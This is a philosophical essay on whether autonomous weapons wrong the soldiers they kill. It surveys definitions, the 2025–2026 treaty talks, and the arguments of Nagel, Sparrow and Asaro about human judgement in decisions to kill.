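# Why it matters who decides to kill: recognition, personal relationship and autonomous weapons

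## Autonomous weapons and the question of who decides

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have for decades used guns with something like this ability to shoot down incoming missiles, and almost nobody objects. Autonomous weapons become controversial when the targets are people. Much of the public argument is about whether a machine could tell a soldier from a farmer, and whom to blame when it fails. Philosophers also ask whether a machine that made no mistakes, and killed only enemy soldiers whom the laws of war allow armies to kill, would still wrong them.

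Some philosophers hold what can be called the relational view, that legitimate killing requires a certain relation between a human killer and the person killed, whatever the outcome. A human being has to direct the attack at the victim as a person, acknowledge what makes him a target, and answer for the choice. On this view, when a weapon finds its own victims, no human does these things. The view goes back to a 1972 essay in which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel described hostility as a relation between persons. Its opponents think that what matters is who dies and how, and that a machine that kills fewer civilians than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier would be an improvement.

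### Drones, guns, mines and missiles

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, traces the usual definition of autonomous weapons to the US Department of Defense. In 2012 the department defined them as weapons that, once switched on, could select and engage (attack) targets with no further input from an operator. It distinguished these from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has already selected. It called autonomous weapons "human-supervised" if a human monitored them and could override them.

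Remotely piloted weapons differ from autonomous ones, though newspapers often call both "drones". An American Reaper aircraft has no crew on board. Software may fly it or keep a moving truck in the frame, but an operator far away watches through its cameras, chooses the target and fires. The common worry that drones make war too easy for political leaders is therefore not fundamentally about autonomy. Distance also does not seem to numb the operators. Horowitz cites research in which drone pilots suffered post-traumatic stress disorder at about the same rate as pilots in cockpits.

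*Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) describes several practical reasons why armed forces want weapons that work without a human operator. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a constant, heavy flow of data by satellite, and a capable enemy would attack the satellites early in a war. A submarine near the enemy has to keep radio silence, which rules out control by radio. Air combat can depend on decisions that pilots must make in seconds. Operators also get bored, make errors and have to be paid.

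Guns that fire by themselves already exist. More than two dozen militaries use weapons like the Phalanx, a close-in defence gun, against incoming missiles and aircraft. Normally an operator identifies the threat and fires. When too many threats arrive at once for a person to handle, the operator turns on an automatic mode in which the computer aims and shoots, and keeps a switch to stop it. Under the Pentagon's definition, this is an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

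An antipersonnel landmine is simpler still. Pressure on a sensor sets it off, whether a soldier or a child steps on it, possibly years after the person who laid it has left. No human picks the victim, and it would be odd to say that the mine does. Sparrow puts "decide" in quotation marks when he writes about mines.

Sparrow wants a definition that captures what worries people but excludes mines and Phalanx guns. He counts a weapon as autonomous if it meets two conditions. First, its users can leave it to identify possible targets and choose which to attack, without human oversight. Second, it is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom or what it will attack, and why. The first condition matches the Pentagon's definition. The second excludes the Phalanx, because its crew knows well enough what it will shoot at, and the mine, because it is too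 simple, even though nobody knows who will step on it. Sparrow's clearest example of an autonomous weapon is one whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning, so that people would struggle to explain an attack without talking as if the machine had reasons.

This definition is rough and ready, as he says, but the uncertainty he builds into it matters for the moral argument. It is easy to say that a commander chose to kill a particular man if the commander knew the weapon would hit him, and much harder if the commander did not know.

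People keep disputing definitions partly because the obvious wording covers too much. Horowitz points out that if a homing munition "selects" its target, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. Pilots today fire the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, at aircraft they cannot see, and the missile guides itself to the target by radar, yet hardly anyone calls it autonomous. The Israeli Harpy is more of a borderline case. It circles over an area until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, whether the radar stands on a military base or on the roof of a school.

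Sparrow sees a different difficulty: a definition can settle the moral question before anyone has argued it. People who think of autonomous weapons as sophisticated landmines will not see why they cause concern, and people who reserve the word "autonomous" for a moral agent with free will have nothing to worry about, because no engineer knows how to build one.

Governments disagree over how to define an autonomous weapon because the definition determines what a treaty would cover. They are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a Group of Governmental Experts is doing the drafting. The group's working draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and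 engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human has set the parameters of its targets, for example by programming it to attack any armed man in a certain valley.

*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament monitors at Reaching Critical Will, records an objection to the word "lethal" on the grounds that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it. The chair kept the word but added a sentence so that the description would still cover systems that in some uses only injure people or wreck objects. The December draft also leaves room to exclude certain types of system later. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states in August not to narrow the description.

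### What the rules of war allow

Jus in bello is the set of moral and legal rules on conduct within a war. Separate rules cover the decision to start one, so a soldier on the wrong side can still follow jus in bello. The rule of distinction allows attacks on military objects and combatants (roughly, the people who take a direct part in the fighting) and forbids attacks on civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths are excessive relative to the military gain. A combatant who surrenders, or who is out of the fight because of wounds or sickness, is no longer a lawful target.

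Applying these rules requires knowledge of the world. Sparrow notes that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and a disused tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. To judge proportionality, an attacker has to know what destroying the target would gain, what other means are available, and whether the chance is likely to come again.

The rules are also so permissive that they let an army kill an enemy conscript asleep in his barracks, even though he may never have fired a shot or wanted to be there. In the traditional view he is liable to be killed, meaning that something he has done or become removes his ordinary claim not to be killed. The relational view has to explain how killing him with an autonomous weapon could still wrong him, which is harder than explaining how it could wrong a civilian.

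### The weapons and the talks in late 2026

It is hard to establish from outside whether any army now lets a machine choose which people to kill. Activists cited in an Associated Press report, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), say armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some conflict zones, though not widely. In a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International spoke slightly more cautiously of growing reports of testing and deployment. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) cautions that public information often does not show how far a human took part in a given attack. According to journalists' investigations, the Israeli army has used two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to find targets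 in Gaza. These are decision-support systems, software that proposes targets for a human to approve, and *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (Prompt Media, 2026) warns against confusing them with weapons that carry out attacks themselves. In the United Nations talks, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after what Austria's delegate described as last-minute changes by a few delegations and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The review conference ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a United Nations committee to negotiate one, but the convention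 works by consensus, and *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (ABC Color, 2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text.

### Three objections that often run together

Campaigners tend to list their objections to autonomous weapons together. Three of the objections need to be considered separately, because an answer to one may not answer the others.

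The most familiar objection is that the machine will kill the wrong people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Sparrow treats as the leading advocate of these weapons, thinks robots may instead become better than human soldiers at avoiding this. A robot can take more risk to make sure of a target because it has no life to lose, and it feels neither fear nor anger. Sparrow answers that Arkin underrates the problem. The machine has to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, in bad light and while moving, and then work out whether the man with the rifle is a fighter. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not put wounded and surrendering fighters at serious risk. These are strong reasons for caution now, but better engineering can weaken them, and machine vision has improved a good deal since 2016. Sparrow concedes that telling targets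 apart may be much easier in narrowly restricted settings. He concludes that none of these criticisms shows autonomous weapons to be inherently incapable of telling lawful from unlawful targets.

Another objection is that nobody will be accountable. Horowitz imagines a robot soldier that is sent to clear a building of insurgents and kills the civilians inside. The programmer never foresaw the situation, and the commander could not reasonably have predicted what the machine would do. If neither is fairly to blame, there is a responsibility gap. Horowitz doubts that the problem is unsolvable. Armies already hold commanders accountable for their units' crimes and could extend the rule to machines, though this would sometimes be unfair to the commander. He also asks why the standard should be higher here than elsewhere, since no individual answered for the malfunction when an American Patriot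 missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

Suppose both problems are solved. The weapon attacks an enemy soldier in open desert, with no civilians for miles. He is a lawful target, he has not tried to surrender, and the machine would have held its fire if he had. A named officer sent the weapon out and accepts full legal responsibility for what it does. Yet no human considered this soldier or decided that he in particular should die. The remaining objection is that killing him this way wrongs him. People usually put it in terms of dignity or respect, and it is the only one of the three objections that would still apply to a perfect machine.

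The concern about who decides barely appears in the diplomatic drafting. The December 2025 draft calls for human judgement and control so that the use of the weapons complies with international law, which makes the human a safeguard against unlawful results. It mentions "ethical considerations" only in passing. In August the ICRC proposed banning weapons that a person's presence can trigger, citing mainly the danger to wounded and surrendering fighters, likely use by police forces, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups and criminals. A government could accept all of these arguments and still not object to the machine in the desert. The ICRC's public appeals go further. After the November conference it repeated that states must never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, a demand that makes no exception for machines that decide well.

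The relational view concerns whether the demand has a sound basis. The objection about error is irrelevant to that question, and the objection about accountability bears on it only slightly. A law can make an officer liable to punishment or a state liable for compensation even if no one had a reason for killing this soldier in particular. Defenders of the relational view want a fuller kind of answerability, in which a person can be asked to justify the killing and held responsible for it. An officer who sent a machine into the desert can explain why he sent it. Whether that also explains why this man died depends on what counts as a human decision to kill, and before that on why a soldier should be owed such an explanation at all. Nagel's essay addresses this prior question.

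## Nagel's account of hostility as a relation between persons

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) set out to show that some restrictions on how armies fight have a moral basis and do not rest only on custom or usefulness. He was writing during the Vietnam War, and the American public seemed to him apathetic about its atrocities. He thought no elaborate theory was needed to explain why the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers, was wrong, because it served no strategic purpose. He was more interested in cases where killing the wrong people would help.

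One of Nagel's examples is a man who believes he can halt a campaign of terrorism by obliterating a village with bombs. Utilitarians think people should produce as much good and as little evil as they can, so they think the man should bomb the village if that is the lesser evil. Absolutists, in Nagel's sense, think nobody may do certain things to people, whatever good would come of it. Murder, which he defines as the deliberate killing of the harmless, is one of them. An absolutist still cares about consequences and can pursue good ones by other means, but will not weigh up the bombing at all.

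Utilitarians can defend rules of war too, for instance because an exception that works once may set a disastrous precedent. Nagel did not trust such reasons to hold, because he thought that once officials start calculating, they can always find enough future freedom or prosperity to outweigh the dead. He drew on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who had opposed Oxford University's honorary degree for Harry Truman, the president who ordered the atomic bombings. She pointed out that Truman did not invent the policy of killing civilians in large numbers. All sides had practised it for some time before Hiroshima, and some raids with ordinary bombs killed more people.

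The absolutist ban covers what people deliberately do to others, not everything that happens to others as a result. A ban on causing any innocent death could be impossible to obey. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two dying patients will lose one of them whatever she does, but she does not kill the one who goes without. Catholic theologians draw the line with the doctrine of double effect, which forbids causing an innocent death as an end or a means but sometimes allows it as a foreseen side effect. Nagel found this useful but too easy to manipulate. Suppose pilots bomb a village of a hundred people, believing twenty are guerrillas. Killing everyone seems to be their means of killing the guerrillas, but they can reply that their means was to bomb the area where the guerrillas were, and the other deaths were a side effect. Nagel preferred to say that anyone who bombs the village slaughters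 the civilians in it.

Nagel argues that the wish for clean hands cannot be the basic reason against murder, because murder can only dirty someone's hands if there is already something wrong with it. This is his answer to critics, who sometimes accuse absolutists of caring more about clean hands than about other people's lives, but he still has to explain what is wrong with murder.

### Hostility and its true object

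Nagel starts by observing that war, conflict and aggression are relations between persons. What a man does usually affects more people than he deals with directly, and he should take all of them into account. But there may also be special principles about how to treat the people he deals with directly. For hostility, Nagel proposes the principle that anyone who treats a person with hostility must be able to justify it by something about that person that makes the treatment appropriate. This restricts whom one may attack, since nothing about some people justifies attacking them. It also restricts how one may attack the rest.

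Nagel thinks people already know this principle as the difference between fighting clean and fighting dirty. A candidate for office is sure that her opponent is a dangerous demagogue and that she cannot beat him by conventional means. She could blackmail him over his wife's alcoholism, flatten his supporters' tyres on election day, stuff the ballot boxes or have him assassinated. Some of these methods are illegal and some might backfire, but Nagel thinks they are also wrong because they have nothing to do with her reason for opposing him, which is what he would do in office. They attack him, or people around him, wherever they happen to be vulnerable.

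In Nagel's other example, which doesn't involve election law, a passenger is arguing with a taxi driver about an excessive fare. Nagel says it would be inappropriate for the passenger to taunt the driver about his accent or smear chewing gum on his windscreen, even if the driver insults the passenger's race or dumps the contents of his suitcase in the street. He thinks hostility must be directed at its true object, meaning the person who provoked it and, more specifically, what is provocative about him.

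The taxi case makes the idea vivid, but it is very different from the bombing of a city. Most people who are horrified by Hiroshima would probably mention the number of dead before they mentioned that the attack was aimed at something irrelevant. Nagel would answer that someone who objects only to the number of dead has no objection left if dropping the bomb saved more lives than it took.

Nagel finds the relation behind the principle "difficult to state". Roughly, he says, whatever we do intentionally to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", someone with his own point of view, and we must intend him to receive it as a subject. It should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just ...", and he should be able to recognise it and see himself as its object. Sparrow later called this an interpersonal relationship.

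Surgery is consistent with Nagel's account, even though a surgeon cuts into an unconscious patient without addressing him, because the operation is part of a course of treatment that the doctor can offer the patient face to face and that the patient can accept as a response to his needs. Nagel says that a hostile act does not get its meaning from such a wider context. It can express only a limited range of attitudes, and these depend on something the victim is or does, or at least on what the attacker believes about him.

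Without this background, an attack becomes what Nagel calls a "purely bureaucratic operation". The attacker may be using the victim to get at someone else, or he may feel no hostility towards anyone and just be taking the easiest path to a goal. In both cases he operates on the victim much as a surgeon would, but without a surgeon's relationship with a patient. "Bureaucratic" has little to do with offices and paperwork here, since a man alone with a rifle can treat people this way and a general staff can in principle avoid it.

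### What the attacker could say to the victim

To explain why no benefit could justify such treatment, Nagel asks whether an attacker could justify it to the victim. Someone who leaves a person behind on a sinking ship can explain that he has to save the others. A doctor who operates on an unwilling child can say that the child would see the point if he could understand. A soldier could even say, while bayoneting an enemy, "It's either you or me." But a torturer cannot really tell his prisoner that he must pull out his fingernails to get the names of his confederates. Nor could anyone tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give the Japanese government an incentive to surrender.

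A utilitarian would reply that he can say exactly that, if the numbers justify the act, and that a reasonable victim would see the point. Nagel anticipates this reply and admits that his test does not go very far. He responds that the utilitarian is offering a justification to the world at large, which the victim is supposed to appreciate like everyone else. Treating someone horribly puts the attacker in a special relation to the victim, and the attacker may have to defend the act by appeal to other features of that relation.

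The test does not require anyone to speak or the victim to agree, and the child on the operating table does neither. The test also differs slightly from the principle about true objects. The man on the sinking ship hears a reason that is entirely about other people, yet it seems good enough, presumably because leaving him there is not an attack on him. If his rescuer had thrown him overboard to make room, the same reason would seem much worse.

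Nagel suspects that the disagreement comes from two ways of seeing oneself. The absolutist sees himself as a small being dealing with others in a large world, and owes his justifications to the people he deals with. The utilitarian sees himself as a benevolent bureaucrat who distributes benefits to countless others, whether or not he has anything to do with them. Nagel does not prove that the absolutist's picture should take priority.

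The American philosopher Stephen Darwall later gave a much fuller theory of reasons that people address to one another. In a 1977 article, *Two Kinds of Respect*, he distinguished appraisal respect, or esteem for someone's character or abilities, from recognition respect, or giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. A soldier can owe recognition respect to an enemy he rightly despises. Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) connects recognition respect with accountability. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could tell him that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it, which would also give a bystander a reason to help. Or you could demand that he get off because he has no business standing there. You address this demand to him, and you assume that you have the authority to make it and that he is accountable to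 you if he ignores it.

On this view, the speech to the people of Hiroshima fails because it treats their deaths as one item in the state of the world and ignores their standing to object. The theory also helps explain the idea that a killer should be answerable, since respecting a person partly means accepting that he can demand a justification. Although a dead man cannot demand anything, Darwall thinks moral demands also come from the wider community of persons, so others can make them on his behalf.

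In the literature on autonomous weapons, The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* comes closest to Nagel's account. It describes an interpersonal relationship as one in which each side can give and take reasons about its treatment. People can then take up considerations that nobody thought relevant beforehand, which makes room for mercy. This description fits a courtroom better than a firefight, where soldiers rarely exchange reasons. If killing in war is to meet this standard, it has to be enough that the killer is open to such reasons, even if nobody gets the chance to offer them.

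### Whom soldiers may attack, and how

Nagel holds that a soldier who machine-guns a man throwing grenades at his position is treating the man as a human being, because he is responding directly to the threat the man poses. Nagel grants that this may seem paradoxical. The soldier could instead shoot the man's wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him and make him easy to capture. This could save the man's life, but it would use his family, who are not threatening anyone, as a mere means. Nagel calls this Hiroshima on a smaller scale. Bombing a city wrongs the people in it, and it also fails to show minimal respect to the enemy government and army, because it attacks them through the lives of their countrymen rather than through their power to fight.

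This lets Nagel distinguish combatants from civilians. In his definition of murder, "innocent" means currently harmless and has little to do with moral guilt. Soldiers may not kill a hairdresser in an enemy city even if he supports his government's wicked policies, but they may kill a conscript who is driving his tank towards them with deep regret and nothing but love in his heart. Workers who supply the enemy's army are harder to classify. Nagel argues that soldiers are dangerous because they are armed and using their arms, so contributing to their weapons adds to the threat, but feeding them only keeps them alive as human beings. He concludes that it is wrong to attack farmers and food suppliers, even though an army cannot fight without food.

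The same thought limits how soldiers may attack other soldiers. Medics deal with needs that every human being has, so soldiers should leave them alone, even if shooting them would be more efficient. Poison, starvation and weapons designed to disfigure attack "the men, not the soldiers". Dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, do much more damage than the combat situation calls for. Nagel calls the use of napalm and flamethrowers an atrocity in all circumstances he can imagine, whoever the target is.

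### Nagel's doubts

In a footnote, Nagel then wonders whether he has said too much, since ordinary bullets also kill people and nothing is more permanent than death. He writes that he is not at all sure why soldiers may try to kill those who are trying to kill them, rather than merely try to stop them with force that might also be fatal. This is a serious gap, because if the quarrel is only with the soldier and not with the man, it is hard to see why it should ever be right to aim at the man's death. As it stands, the principle explains why soldiers must not burn an enemy with napalm better than it explains why they may shoot to kill.

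Convention also affects which attacks seem relevant to a quarrel. If someone insults you, punching him seems relevant in a way that flattening his tyres does not. Nagel thinks this is because in our culture a punch is an insult as well as an injury. He calls this kind of convention "perfectly unobjectionable", but it means that whether an attack is appropriate can depend partly on what people take it to express. Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons relies on this concession.

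Nagel also qualifies his absolutism. He thinks it may become impossible to obey the prohibitions when the reasons for breaking them are overwhelmingly strong and extremely certain. A person may then have to do something terrible without being able to claim that it was justified. People often put themselves in situations where every option is wrong, for instance by becoming engaged to two people. Nagel suggests that a blameless person may also end up in such a situation. This contradicts the common assumption that if someone ought to do something, they can do it. Nagel would rather give up that assumption than pretend that every moral problem has a solution.

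Nagel went further in his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, saying that strong enough reasons of the general good may override constraints on how we treat people, and that he is not certain the constraints exist. This matters for autonomous weapons because someone can believe that they wrong the soldiers they kill and still think that saving enough civilian lives would outweigh the wrong.

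### Objections to the account

Utilitarians doubt that the rules of war need this foundation. Richard Brandt made their case at the US Military Academy in 1980, on a panel with Nagel. Both talks appear in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (Rains and McRee, 1980). Brandt wanted armies to adopt whatever rules would do most for the long-term welfare of everyone affected, including enemy soldiers. The rules had to be simple enough to use in combat. He cited an army manual that ruled out using an atomic weapon if it would cause more than 5 per cent civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He doubted that anyone who started from a vague principle like respect for persons could argue convincingly for any rules of nuclear war. *Rules of war and moral reasoning* (Hare, 1972) had appeared in the same journal issue as Nagel's essay. In it, Hare argued similarly that people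 should learn general principles that have good consequences and keep more specific ones for particular cases.

In the talk that Rains and McRee printed, Nagel replied to Brandt, who had argued that NATO could use tactical nuclear weapons if the values at stake were important enough and nothing else would work. Nagel objected that such a principle is addressed only to the side in the right. The corresponding advice to the other side would be "If you're in the wrong, surrender", which is useless because both governments will think they are in the right. Each can set the stakes as high as it likes and then justify almost any means. Nagel wanted rules that mortal enemies could both recognise as valid, such as a rule against killing civilians.

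This reply works well against the particular principle Brandt proposed for NATO, but less well against his method, since he also suggested choosing the rules that nations would agree to if they did not know which would be stronger in a future war. The reply also does not support any special objection to autonomous weapons, because two enemies could both accept a rule that permits them if both expected to lose fewer civilians.

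A more abstract objection is that absolutist prohibitions look irrational because, as Scheffler (1985) explains, they seem to require us sometimes to do less good, or prevent less evil, than we could. Nagel took this problem seriously in his 1979 lectures. He imagines that you have had a car accident on a lonely road and your friends are badly hurt. You find a house where an old woman is looking after her grandchild. She has a car, but she is terrified of you and locks herself in the bathroom, and you cannot find the keys. You could probably make her tell you where they are by twisting the child's arm outside the door. A twisted arm is a small evil compared with your friends' injuries, but most people would hesitate. The puzzle is how there can be a reason not to twist an arm that is not equally a reason to stop others from twisting arms.

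Nagel responds to the suggestion that people hesitate only because they have a useful inhibition against hurting children. He replies that this does not explain what people seem to see in such a case. They take themselves to have a very strong reason not to hurt this child, not just a reluctance they might be glad to have, and the general usefulness of the inhibition does nothing to justify that conviction. This fairly answers anyone who says that the inhibition explains everything. It does not show that the conviction is true, and Nagel does not claim that it does.

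Other critics accept that there are limits on whom soldiers may kill, but think Nagel drew them in the wrong place. A soldier who defends her country against an unjust invasion is a threat to the invaders, so by Nagel's principle they may shoot her. Few people would accept this reasoning outside war. A bank robber who shoots at the police cannot justify it by saying that they were a threat to him. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar 2017) describes how a school led by the philosopher Jeff McMahan has undermined the older view, defended by Michael Walzer, that soldiers who obey the rules fight permissibly whatever their side is fighting for. Nagel would say that conduct is a separate question from the cause, and at West Point he cited Rommel's campaigns in North Africa as a bad cause fought by acceptable methods. Separating the two questions may be the right way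 to write rules for both sides, but it does not show that the invader does the defender no wrong.

The account also has trouble with a conscript asleep in his barracks, who is currently harmless. To agree with the law that an enemy may kill him, Nagel would have to say that the threat belongs to the army and that the conscript shares in it as a member. Then the "something about that person" which justifies the attack can be merely that he wears a uniform, which a sensor can detect.

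A rival explanation of the rules leaves out attitudes. According to *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, another paper by Lazar, philosophers of war agreed until recently that killing in war can be just only if it violates nobody's rights, because the targets have lost or forfeited them. Walzer and McMahan both accepted this, though they disagreed about who has lost these rights. If they are right, a killing is legitimate because of a fact about the target, and it is not obvious why the killer's attitude to him should matter. A defender of Nagel can reply that a soldier who has lost his right not to be killed still has some claims, since it would still be wrong to poison him. But the claim not to be poisoned is mainly about suffering. A claim to recognition would need a separate argument, because a soldier may suffer no more when a machine chooses him than when a person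 does.

### What an autonomous weapon might fail to do

Under Nagel's formula, an attack should be directed at its true object, it should express an attitude to the person attacked, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. An attack can meet some of these demands without meeting the others.

Suppose a soldier kills a prisoner in revenge for a dead friend. He hates this man in particular and tells him why. The prisoner can recognise the attitude that the killing expresses, but he is disarmed and harmless, so he is no longer a proper object of attack. A rifleman shoots advancing enemy soldiers while thinking only about reaching the next ridge before dark. He shoots the right people, and they can see that he is shooting at them and why, but he treats them as obstacles. A commando watches an enemy officer for days, decides that he must die because of the attacks he is directing,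 and shoots him in his sleep. The officer is a proper object of attack and the commando has an attitude to him, but the officer never learns that anyone attacked him. If Nagel required the victim to notice the attack, he would have to condemn every successful ambush. A more charitable reading is that the victim need only be able to recognise the attack if he knew the facts, just as the child would accept the surgery if he could understand it.

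When a faultless autonomous weapon kills the soldier in the desert, it hits him because its sensors classify him as a combatant. It does not get at him through his family or attack anything irrelevant to the fighting, so it seems to reach its true object. But whether it does depends on which of two things the principle requires. It may require only that something about the soldier would justify the attack. In that case a stray explosion that happened to kill only enemy soldiers would also pass, which seems too lax. Or it may require that somebody attack him for that reason. The officer who launched the weapon had a reason to attack enemy soldiers in that area, but it is disputable whether this counts as a reason to attack this man.

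The weapon is most likely to fail the demand for an attitude. If it has no attitudes of its own, any attitude has to come from the officer, who has never seen the soldier and may be thinking only about denying a stretch of desert to the enemy. That resembles Nagel's bureaucratic operation, in which the attacker takes the easiest path to a goal. But this is not conclusive, because Nagel does not ask soldiers to know their enemies personally. He says their conflict is with the soldier and not with his existence as a human being, so the officer may need to know only that he is an enemy soldier. An attitude to enemy soldiers in general might then count as an attitude to each of them. Nagel never says how general an attitude can be before it becomes an attitude to the situation instead. Much the same problem arises for an artillery officer who fires at people he cannot see.

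It is harder to say whether the soldier could recognise himself as the object of the attack. If he sees the weapon diving at him, he can work out that the enemy army is trying to kill him because he is fighting for the other side. He may not know why it selected him and not the man beside him, and if the weapon is as unpredictable as Sparrow's definition requires, its users may not know either. But soldiers under shellfire often don't know this either. More basically, he cannot recognise an attitude that nobody has, so whether this demand is met depends largely on whether the previous one is.

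The officer could still justify the killing to the dead man's family by saying that he was an enemy soldier and that we were at war with his army. This justification is about the soldier and what made him dangerous, unlike anything an officer could have said to the people of Hiroshima. But the officer cannot say that he considered this man and decided that he had to die. Nor can he say that the machine did it. In the 1979 lectures, Nagel argues that the constraints apply to harm we intentionally permit as well as harm we do, so it would be no better to let someone else twist the child's arm for the same purpose. Likewise, an officer who sends out a weapon so that it will kill enemy soldiers is responsible for an intentional killing. This takes away the officer's excuse, but it also helps defenders of these weapons, who can now say that a human being killed the soldier.

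## Asaro's argument that the decision to kill cannot be delegated

Nagel's principle implies that an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon is responsible for the people it kills. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argued that the officer also does wrong by letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it decides correctly. In 2009 he had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sparrow and two others, to press governments to discuss a ban. Asaro argues from human rights and the laws of war, rather than from what it is to be hostile to someone, as Nagel does, and tries to show that they already contain a duty not to delegate killing to machines.

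### The argument in steps

Asaro does not number the steps, but they are roughly these:

1. Everyone has a right to life, and anyone who kills a person overrides that right.
2. Nobody may override it arbitrarily. Someone must first make a considered and informed judgement that the killing is legitimate.
3. Only human beings can make that kind of judgement.
4. People with authority to kill may therefore pass it on only to other people, who can judge for themselves and take responsibility.
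5. So nobody may give an automated process the authority to start lethal force without a human judgement "in each and every case".

Asaro applies the duty to police forces, border guards and prisons as well as to war, and thinks similar arguments might cover automated arrests, deportations and evictions. The duty still allows much of the automation that armies already use. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro calls a weapon system autonomous if it carries out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. The treaty he wants would restrict how people decide to use any weapon, whereas earlier arms treaties restricted particular weapons because of their effects.

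The fourth step is based on how armies delegate authority. A commander-in-chief delegates it through many ranks down to a private, but at every rank a person has to determine that force is appropriate and answer for it. An officer who passes this obligation to a subordinate still has to oversee that subordinate. An officer cannot pass it to a machine, because a machine cannot take on an obligation.

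Most of the dispute is about the third step, which Asaro supports in two ways. First, he says that no known computer system can weigh contradictory interpretations of a law and draw insight from them, and that perhaps none ever will. This was a fair claim in 2012, but language models can now set out both sides of a legal dispute tolerably well, so an argument that relied on it would need checking against every new generation of machines. Second, he says that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a human judge. He distinguishes the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all.

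Asaro therefore isn't troubled that machines may come to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. If a system could tell civilians from combatants better than any human, he would want soldiers to use it for advice, with a person still deciding whether to kill.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes a case that is difficult for Asaro's view. An officer in a just war needs to capture an important position. She can send soldiers who she believes will attack civilians, or machines that distinguish civilians from soldiers very accurately. It seems permissible to send the machines. Asaro could reply that a human should approve each of their attacks from a distance, but if the enemy is jamming the radio link, he would have to tell her to give up the position. He does say that we should resist the idea that any end is desirable enough to justify any means. This puts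 him close to Nagel's absolutist, though he does not share Nagel's worry that extreme cases might make the prohibitions impossible to obey.

### Courts and the rules of war

Asaro's model of legitimate judgement is a court. However carefully legislators write a law, judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries have to help work out whether it fits the case at hand. He describes due process as, in essence, the right to question the rules and how they apply to a given case, and to appeal to human understanding. Even a program that issued the same verdicts as a good judge would leave the defendant with nobody to appeal to. Asaro concludes that human judgement is part of justice itself. Software may help judges, but they still have to consider the evidence themselves. He extends this requirement to all agents of the state who make decisions about a person's human rights, which would include a soldier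 deciding whether to shoot.

He then argues that the laws of war already presuppose such judgement. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so applying the principle of distinction is not just a matter of seeing who is a civilian and who is a combatant, as people often assume. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act must meet three requirements to count as direct participation. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill people or destroy things that the law protects. It must cause the harm directly. It must also be designed to support one side against the other. Suppose a man with a rifle is standing at a roadblock outside his village. Soldiers may attack him if he is waiting to ambush them, but if he is only keeping looters away from his neighbours, he is still a protected civilian. The soldiers have to work out what he is doing and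 why, even though he may look the same in both cases.

Proportionality requires even more interpretation. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, describes an easy and a hard version of the problem. The easy version is choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school, which a computer could do, at least in principle. The hard version is deciding whether the military gain would justify any attack near the school. Asaro thinks there are no fixed values to look up for such decisions, because people partly set the values by making them. He says military necessity presupposes human judgement too, but he argues for this much less. Presumably he means that someone has to ask whether this killing serves any purpose in the campaign.

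All this shows that the people who wrote the rules expected human beings to apply them, but it is less clear that the rules require it. The diplomats who drafted the Geneva Conventions in 1949 had no reason to consider machines. Legislators who wrote early traffic laws also assumed that every car had a human driver, and few people think this settles whether driverless cars are acceptable.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, American law professors who opposed a ban, had complained that the objection to removing humans from the decision is difficult to debate because it rests on a moral principle that "one either accepts or does not". Asaro answers that the principle is implicit in the laws of war and in the structure of law generally. He is right that it has some basis in law. But if the law merely assumes that humans will do the fighting, governments could drop that assumption, and Asaro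 would need a moral reason why they should not.

### What a person does in judging

Asaro's moral reason is that applying the principle of distinction means "giving consideration to human lives that might be lost" as well as sorting people correctly. He thinks every killing deserves human attention because taking a life is so serious. He writes of consideration more often than recognition, but means much the same thing. A person who judges that someone may be killed understands that a life is at stake, weighs it against the purpose of the attack, and can feel compassion and hold back. A machine may correctly label the target a combatant without doing any of this.

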